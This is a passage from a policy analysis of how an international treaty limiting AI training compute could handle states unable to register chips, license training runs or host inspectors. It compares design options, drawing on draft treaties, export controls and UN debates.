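The drafts have become more specific about what a government must do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ operations and regulation above 10²¹. Each party would report the location of its large stocks of chips, investigate credible threats, and report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. It would also have to test regularly whether it could detect and stop a dangerous training run. Every party has the same duties, whatever its means. The regular test may be the hardest of them for a weak state, because the state must know what the computers in a building are doing before it takes the easier step of cutting off their electricity.

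Scholefield and colleagues suggest a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above the threshold unless the risk proved unacceptable. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause the project. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to identify their customers and report how much each used.

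Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and mention five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. Researchers they cite recommend regional institutes for countries that lack the necessary experts.

Under MIRI's draft, a government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. It would also need an agency that knows which researchers in the country work on related subjects and can penalise those who break the rules.

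Some of the deadlines are short. A government would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, 36 hours to acknowledge another party's complaint and five days to answer it. Governments already miss many of WHO's 24-hour deadlines, even though they only have to send a first reply about a possible outbreak.

The 120-day limit also conflicts with MIRI's own plan for the search. The plan covers clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but it allows two years to find the smallest ones. A state that followed the plan could be in breach of the treaty for more than a year and a half.

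None of the drafts estimates how many people a state would need to carry out these duties. The table gives rough judgements for a country with a few data centres.

| Duty | Law needed | Staff needed | Technical skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Power to make owners and sellers report | A few clerks, and people to check what they receive | Low to moderate |
| Declare data centres | Access to planning and electricity records | One or two officials | Low |
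| License training | A ban, with licences as exceptions | A team of reviewers, or hardly anyone if foreign inspectors decide | Very high |
| Admit inspectors | Right of entry to private sites, protection for trade secrets | A small office that can act within a day | Low |
| Investigate firms | Search powers, penalties, protection for whistleblowers | Police, prosecutors and judges | Moderate to high |
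| Control shipments | Customs and export laws | Officers at ports, airports and land borders | Moderate |
| Report to other parties | Little | One or two officials | Low, if someone has collected the data |

Only licensing clearly requires experts in AI. Most of the other work is ordinary administration, such as keeping a company register, reading customs records and taking a firm to court. A country could therefore fall short for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, Liberia's post-war prosecution service would have found it at least as hard to pursue a company for hiding chips as for hiding money.

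Who pays is mostly left open. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the members of its governing council, initially just the United States and China, would fund the international body. A poor country would owe no dues, but it would have to run its own domestic agency, and no article creates a fund for that.

The list of duties may also be too short. MIRI's draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think that running existing models would obviously speed up dangerous research much. They warned that if models became capable of this, governments would have to control inference too, which would need more intrusive checks. Models have improved a great deal since then. Supervising inference would take more skill than counting chips, because the same chips can run a harmless translation service or a team of AI systems doing research.

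### What inspectors could do for a state

An international body could take over much of the technical work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. One is to check that declared computing follows the rules, and the other is to check that there is no undeclared computing. They describe six methods:

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
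- Devices attached to the cables could examine the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, to test whether a declared task accounts for all the work done.
- Employees could report violations through a protected channel.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies could collect their own evidence.

Baker and colleagues think the three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. Cheats could probably get around the other three until researchers solve a long list of problems. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism doesn't extend to small clusters.

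Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but that most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This helps weak host states, because admitting inspectors takes much less capacity than developing a tamper-proof sensor.

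Under MIRI's draft, which uses physical access in this way, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations before it began. The host government would have to report the run, with its code and data, but would not need its own experts to judge whether the run was safe. The most technical duty in the table would then require very little capacity from the host, although its government would have to let officials from two foreign powers decide what happens in its data centres.

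New chips would also be easy for most governments to track, because the tracking would start at the factory. The few places that make the most advanced chips and their main components, such as Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, have capable administrations. If inspectors recorded every chip there and followed it to a declared site, a country that only bought chips would mainly have to confirm that they arrived.

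Inspectors are much less useful for finding chips that nobody has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals to see which would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation fell. They expect that finding hidden sites would become unworkable first, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and leaves fewer records, while inspectors could still supervise declared chips and track new ones. They also found that the proposals concentrate on supervising declared chips and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden sites.

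Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility but not legal or political obstacles, so the real difficulties are probably greater. The international body MIRI proposes, for example, would have no intelligence service and would rely on what its members chose to share. Both the United States and China would have to agree to a challenge inspection.

An international body is weakest at the task that depends most on the host state's own police, tax office and customs service. Foreign inspectors can look at sales records only if someone has kept them, and they can't run an undercover operation in another country without raising serious sovereignty problems. A state with a weak administration will also do this work badly, so neither the international body nor the state can fully make up for the other's weakness.

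### Where the computing power is

Nobody publishes a complete count of the AI chips in each country. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that the largest cloud companies offered AI chips from data centres in just over 30 countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated the same year that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the data covered only a minority of the world's total and Chinese clusters are harder to find.

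Counts of all data centres can be a misleading guide to computing power for AI. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, quote a directory that lists 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. China has fewer than the United Kingdom on this list, although China has far more computing power for AI. Many of these buildings store emails or process payments and contain few or no AI chips.

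More is known about who owns advanced AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to particular companies. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, had no known owner. But a company in California may keep its chips in Malaysia or Norway, and the treaty duties would fall mainly on the country where the chips are.

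A treaty would ask different things of four groups of states, and some countries belong to more than one.

States with leading developers would have every duty in the table, and the United States and China are by far the most important of these states. Cai and Guan report that American companies attracted $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion of private AI investment in 2025, and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. Both governments have the officials and experts they need to comply, so if either broke the treaty, it would probably be unwilling rather than unable to comply.

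Other states mainly host data centres that belong to foreign companies. American and Chinese cloud firms have built such centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The host controls the land, the building permits and the electricity supply, while the company has the engineers and the records of what the chips did. The host is therefore poorly placed to investigate a violation but fairly well placed to prevent one, because before a centre opens it can refuse the licence or make it depend on cameras, inspections and access to records. The company's home government could also order the company to cooperate.

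Transit states, such as Singapore and Malaysia, have ports or trading firms through which chips pass on their way elsewhere. Both countries also host data centres. A transit state's main duty would be to know what is in each shipment and where it is really going.

Most countries have almost no AI chips, so their duties would be to pass a law, keep some watch on imports and report that they have nothing to declare. For now, two officials might be enough for this, the same number that may handle nuclear safeguards in a country with very little nuclear material.

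### How ready are they?

Cai and Guan's report is the fullest recent attempt to compare developing countries' ability to govern AI. It covers five areas: infrastructure, research, investment and industry, skilled people, and institutions such as regulators and data protection laws. Its ratings run from low to medium-high, with no "high" level because hardly any country in the Global South comes near the United States or China overall.

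They then sort states into four types by capability and by what each government seems to want. Most African Union members, such as Kenya and Nigeria, have low to medium capability and treat AI mainly as a means of development. Southeast Asian countries have medium capability and coordinate through flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have more money or larger markets and want to write their own rules. Pacific and Caribbean island states have neither an AI industry nor trained regulators, and mostly adopt rules that others have written.

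The five measures would be better kept separate for a treaty on compute. Infrastructure, research and investment mostly affect how much there is to regulate, while skilled people and institutions affect whether a government can regulate it. A country with many chips and few regulators should worry other parties much more than a country with few of either, but a single overall level could hide that difference. Cai and Guan's measures also leave out customs services and courts, which would handle much of the enforcement.

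They also write that many governments in the Global South are more concerned with warning farmers of bad weather, improving health care and giving people digital identities than with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A health ministry with three good programmers might reasonably keep them rather than send them to look for data centres. The other parties would see a breach, and it would be hard to say whether the country was unable or unwilling to comply.

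The EU provides more direct evidence, from much richer countries. By 2 August 2025, each member had to name the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Many missed the deadline, though counts differ, partly because several members had named authorities only in draft laws. Germany missed it after an early election delayed its legislation.

Few duties are easier than naming an authority, and Germany has plenty of officials, so these delays reflect politics and slow legislatures more than a lack of capacity. Even so, MIRI's 120 days look optimistic, since some governments failed to choose an office in the full year they had after the AI Act took effect. Staffing those offices will be harder, because AI companies pay specialists far more than most governments do.

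In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, citing delays in setting up national authorities and a lack of technical standards. It also proposed to give its own AI office more of the supervision. Moving work to a central body in this way is easier in the EU than under a treaty with no equivalent of the Commission.

Export controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep track of chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought the equivalent of 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. This tenfold range shows how little anyone knows about where these chips go.

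Much of the suspected trade has passed through third countries. This is poor evidence that those countries lack capacity, because they had not agreed to enforce American rules and their companies earn money from trade. Singapore has one of the world's most capable customs services, and in early 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Both governments did more once Washington pressed them, so unwillingness was at least part of the problem.

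In 2025 even the US agency that enforces the controls reportedly had only one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia. A treaty would help by making receiving and transit states responsible too, but many of them still have not set up the export controls that Resolution 1540 has required for weapons materials since 2004. Customs officers who can't recognise a centrifuge part will probably not recognise an AI chip either, unless they can look up its serial number in a register.

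For states with almost no chips, the weak point is the declaration that they have no cluster above the limit. A government with two officials working on the subject could honestly report that it knew of none without having looked. That does little harm while dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, but it would matter much more if they came to need only 40, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers.

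## How should a treaty on advanced computing treat states that cannot meet its duties?

When Niger is slow to modernise its customs checks, its own traders bear most of the cost, and other countries can wait. Parties to a treaty on advanced computing could be much less patient. Only a few states host large numbers of AI chips, but if the researchers who drafted these treaties are right about the danger, one unsupervised site could harm every country.

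Suppose the world has 100 large data centres. Ninety-nine are well supervised, and each of these has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a dangerous training run that nobody notices. The last is in a country that can't supervise it, and the chance there is 1 in 100. That site adds about as much risk as the other 99 combined. Excusing the government from its duty to supervise wouldn't reduce the risk, and neither would punishing it, because the site would still be unsupervised. Either someone else has to supervise the site or the chips have to go elsewhere.

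### One data centre and five officials

Suppose a foreign company runs a data centre in a small country whose AI regulator has five staff. The data centre holds 50,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, which would cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. In under six hours, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training. The draft would also require the government to update its chip register every 90 days and let inspectors in within 24 hours.

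A treaty could deal with this country in at least five ways. The table gives one version of each.

| Design | Who inspects | Who pays | After a missed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty for every state | The five officials | The host government | The host is in breach, like any other party |
| Duties triggered by hosted compute | A larger national office, which the host sets up before the chips arrive | The company, through a licence fee | The company must pause large training runs |
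| Oversight by an international body | Foreign inspectors based at the site | All parties, or companies through a fee | The inspectors send in their own count |
| Large centres only in capable states | The regulator of the country that receives the chips | That country, which also gets the tax revenue | Repeated lapses cost the country its right to host |
| Control through suppliers | Sellers, the operator and the exporting government | Those companies, and the exporter's taxpayers | Suppliers withhold new chips and parts |

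### The same duty for every state

A uniform duty gives companies no reason to look for a lenient host state, which is why the Seabed Disputes Chamber held all sponsoring states to one standard. It also saves the parties from ranking each other's competence. Uniformity is probably the right choice for duties that take little capacity, such as admitting inspectors or banning undeclared computing clusters.

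Supervising training is different, because the five officials would have to review training runs, keep the register, answer complaints and take the company to court if it lied. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five people, once you count weekends and leave. The host would be in breach almost from the start, and declaring it in breach wouldn't make the site safer.

A uniform duty would also burden countries that have nothing to supervise. In 2024, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Many of these countries have no data centres to license, but they would still have to create a licensing office from scratch, with officials they need elsewhere.

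### Duties triggered by hosted compute

The revised small quantities protocols for nuclear material suggest a way to avoid this. A country with few chips would only have to declare them and admit inspectors. The full duty would start when its government decides to license a large centre, rather than when the chips arrive. The government in the example would then have had perhaps a year or two, while the centre was being built, to hire people. A yearly fee of 0.5 percent of the chips' price would raise about $8 million, which could pay dozens of specialists far more than an ordinary official earns.

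But a trigger only settles what a state owes, and the state may still be unable to do it. A government that wants the investment may promise to hire 30 specialists and then find that the country doesn't have them. A regulator that gets its whole budget from one company may hesitate to shut that company down. And if better training methods force the parties to lower the threshold, the full duty could apply to countries that never chose to host large computing facilities.

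To deal with states that promise oversight they can't provide, the treaty could require an outside check of a state's regulator before a company switches on the chips in a data centre there. If the regulator wasn't ready, the state's own data centre would be delayed, and other countries would be no worse off.

### Oversight by an international body

An international inspectorate could share scarce experts among many hosts. Ten inspectors at the example site, at $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the price of the chips. A late report from the government would matter less because the inspectors could count the chips themselves. The five officials could also learn the job by working alongside the inspectors.

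The host would still have to look for undeclared clusters, which is the task outsiders do worst. Governments would also have to agree to create the inspectorate, and the United States has objected to much weaker bodies. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI, which reviews research and has no power over anyone, the US representative called the panel and a related series of talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

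MIRI's draft bypasses the UN by giving the United States and China control of the new body. The US government might find that easier to accept, but in the example, an American company would then have Chinese inspectors in its data centre. The company would worry about its trade secrets, and the host government would have little influence over either inspecting power.

### Large centres only in capable states

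A treaty could instead allow large centres only in states that have shown they can supervise them. People elsewhere could still use AI, since a clinic in one country can send its questions to a model that runs in another. The company in the example would have to move most of its chips abroad, and the host state would lose the jobs and tax revenue.

Some capable states don't comply with their obligations, as Norway showed with its nitrogen oxide emissions. Moving chips from weak hosts to the United States or China would be the safest design if capable states always complied, but it could swap the risk of a host that can't comply for the risk of one that won't.

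Someone would also have to decide which states qualify. General governance scores are too imprecise for this, so the parties would have to audit each regulator. A government that failed its audit would suspect a political motive. It would also lose the income and experience that might have helped it pass later, which was roughly Nauru's complaint about seabed mining.

Shared ownership could make this more acceptable. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool computing resources and expertise to depend less on the two leading powers. Neighbouring countries could, for instance, put a joint centre in whichever of them has the best regulator. The others would have a right to use it, which is more secure than renting from a foreign company but less secure than having a centre at home.

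### Control through suppliers

Suppliers can act even when the host state lacks capacity, just as exporters could have stopped selling CFCs to Bosnia. The United States already controls chips through their sellers, though for its own purposes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a US licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

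"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 1.5 percent of the chips in the example. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one, so a company can't escape it by splitting a site in two. A treaty that based duties on hosted compute could copy this definition.

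The rule also covers changes of use. If the company in the example first serves local banks and later wants to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese firm, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already provided such services got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Guidance from BIS (2026), the US agency in charge of export controls, had not required operators acting in good faith to stop what they were already doing.

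Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might move on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American company could therefore equip the example centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company would need one for the same building. The requirement does not depend on how well the host can supervise the site, and Singapore is on the list despite its very capable customs service.

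That fits the rule's purpose, which BIS (2026) describes as stopping companies from using remote access to get round limits on shipping chips. But it does little for the kind of safety that concerns MIRI. An American company could train a dangerous model at the site without triggering the remote-access control, while a Chinese company running a harmless translation service on 800 chips would trigger it.

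A treaty could attach safety conditions to the same kind of licence. The United States has already tied some chip sales to how buyers will run the equipment. Since January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the US government has been willing to consider certain sales to China case by case if the seller certifies, among other things, that there are checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. A treaty could likewise allow suppliers to sell only to centres that have cameras and admit inspectors.

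Supplier control has two large gaps. A supplier can refuse to send more chips, but the 50,000 already in the building will keep working for years. Somebody still has to check what buyers do, and BIS has had very few officers in Southeast Asia to do it. Supplier control also gives the host no say in rules that govern what happens on its territory.

These designs can be combined. For the country in the example, the most workable treaty would probably impose the full duty when the government licenses the centre, have international inspectors do the technical work, and keep a supply cutoff in reserve. If a host refused inspectors, the fallback would be to keep large centres out of that country.

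### Whose breach is it?

Suppose the example country doesn't send its 90-day register update. The company may have withheld the data, the five officials may not have had time to process it, or the government may be protecting the company.

The treaty could make these cases easier to tell apart by requiring the company to send its data to the host government and the international body at the same time. If the body has the company's copy but nothing from the government, the problem is probably clerical and poses little danger, so the right response is to help the government. If the body has received neither, it can ask the government to order the company to report within, for example, five days.

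One official can send that order in a single letter. If the government sends it and the company still refuses, the breach is mainly the company's, and its home government and suppliers are the ones who can act. If the government won't send the letter, lack of staff is a poor excuse, and the Paris Agreement's compliance committee learned something similar from states that never answered its letters.

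This fits the duty of due diligence, but the test fails if officials and the company agree to send the same false figures. Only inspectors who count the chips, or an employee who reports the deception, would expose it.

Large training runs should stop while the parties work out who is at fault, because the danger is the same whoever is at fault. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, a complete shutdown would cost the company $2.4 million a day. That gives it a strong reason to report, and to press the government to hire more inspectors, as Garuda did in Indonesia. But the pause should depend on the company's own report, because if a missing government report could stop the chips, an official could demand a bribe to file it.

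### What governments say

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in September 2026 raised AI, up from five in 2022. Governments disagree about whether anyone should control it.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for pre-release testing of the most advanced models, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the appeal at the start. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects what other governments said over the following days.

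Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further than the appeal and called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow down advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would control who gets the technology. He was objecting to how a treaty might distribute control, and a government could share that objection and still accept inspections.

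India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each country's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities. That position is hard to reconcile with a rule allowing large centres only in certain states, though India could expect to be one of them. Nigeria objected more to the emphasis on danger. Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking for the president, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia" and listed health care, education and farming among the areas AI could improve.

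Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected control in principle, saying it gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that work with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. A treaty's drafters should probably worry more about this kind of refusal than about a shortage of officials. Argentina has a functioning state, and if it kept to this policy, it could attract data centres whose owners want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, as open registries do with ships.

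Other governments asked for a say in the rules or for help. Barbados argued for rules that every state has had a chance to shape. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a proposed fund for AI capacity and noted that it supplies minerals such as cobalt for AI hardware. Supplying these minerals gives it some bargaining power, even though it has few chips.

A UN committee vote in November showed how easily a question about AI becomes one about who runs the discussion. The committee approved a draft, introduced by Russia, that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on the civilian use of AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release of 25 November, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives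 the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December.

The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the European Union, complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the text two months after launching an appeal for stronger control, so the vote is weak evidence of which governments would accept a treaty on compute. Zambia abstained for a more relevant reason, saying that developing countries had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the next round of UN talks. States that lack the money to take part in negotiations will probably need help to carry out the resulting rules.

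### Offers of help

The UN's most detailed plan for such help, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. Countries would fall into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and the fund would concentrate on the lowest two. It would aim to give each of the weakest countries a minimum of computing power, data and skills, along with a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

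If 40 countries shared the money over four years, each would get about $6 million to $19 million a year, many times the average from the ozone treaty's fund. But the United Nations has no commitments for that amount. Its report suggests that technology companies might donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, or that lenders might cancel debts in return for spending on AI. It also notes that several recent announcements of AI funding gave no source for the money. In September 2026 the Congolese prime minister was still referring to a proposed fund.

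The plan is mostly about helping countries use and develop AI. It includes training for lawmakers and regulators, but the tiers don't measure whether a country can supervise a huge foreign data centre. If assessors counted the 50,000 chips, the country in the example might even look too advanced for help, although most of the chips serve customers abroad. The fund might also tie payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That discourages waste, but a regulator with five staff needs money before it has results to show.

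The UN's 40-member scientific panel has paid more attention to oversight. In July 2026 it warned that poorer countries risked being unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Its November brief, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, finds that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that computing power is less useful without expertise and effective institutions. It also reports that people can get past a model's safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. A five-person regulator with native speakers could test for this better than a large foreign one, so it may have something to contribute as well as to learn.

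China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, partly to help developing countries build capacity, and launched it in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). That month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that without international cooperation AI could widen inequality between countries (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

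When rival powers offer help, a weak state may get more of it, but other parties could also come to distrust its regulator. If China trained the five officials and an American company owned the data centre, the United States might doubt the officials' reports. Training them through a body that both powers accept would avoid this.

Reducing the paperwork would be a cheaper kind of help. Chatham House mentions a Costa Rican suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on minimum common standards, which could include shared definitions, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. If one report satisfied several bodies, an overloaded regulator would have fewer to write.

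### Can compute be both the reward and the thing controlled?

Several researchers have proposed benefit sharing, in which countries that accept limits on AI get a share of what it produces. In 2024 the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested Chips for Peace, under which the leading countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with states that joined, and stop outsiders from undercutting them, for example through export controls.

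The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. Its history also shows a risk of sharing such technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, which India promised to use only for peaceful purposes. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India still had the reactor and the plutonium.

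Offering chips as a reward can also attract states that plan to cheat. Suppose the chips are worth 4 to a government that wants to improve its hospitals and 20 to one that secretly wants to train a banned model. Inspections take up staff time worth 1 to each government, and have a 50 percent chance of stopping the banned training before the government gains anything from it. The honest government gains 3 by accepting and the dishonest one gains 9 on average, so the dishonest one has more reason to accept. The screening described earlier doesn't work here, because it relied on a dishonest state having more to lose by accepting.

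The reward would work better if it were useful to hospitals but not to someone training a banned model. The leading countries could offer free or cheap use of finished models that run in supervised data centres, along with money and training. This offer would be worth about the same to both governments, and the provider could limit how much each one used the models. It would do less for countries such as India that want to build their own models.

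Whether conditions on access are fair depends on what they protect. Refusing a 50,000-chip centre to a country that can't supervise it seems fair if its neighbours would share the danger and the country can still use AI from elsewhere. Refusing it translation software for the same reason seems unfair, because the software poses no comparable danger. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping is strongest when the governments that set the conditions also sell the chips and compete with the buyers. Those governments could partly address the complaint by publishing the conditions in advance, paying for the inspectors that a poor host needs, and letting someone other than the suppliers decide whether the host has qualified.

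Withdrawing the reward raises the same problem. The threat is believable because a provider can cut off remote access within minutes, but the people who lose the service may have nothing to do with the breach. If the five officials missed a deadline, a clinic that uses a foreign model to read X-rays could lose access overnight. The treaty should therefore penalize breaches by withholding permission for new chips and large training runs, without cutting off ordinary services.
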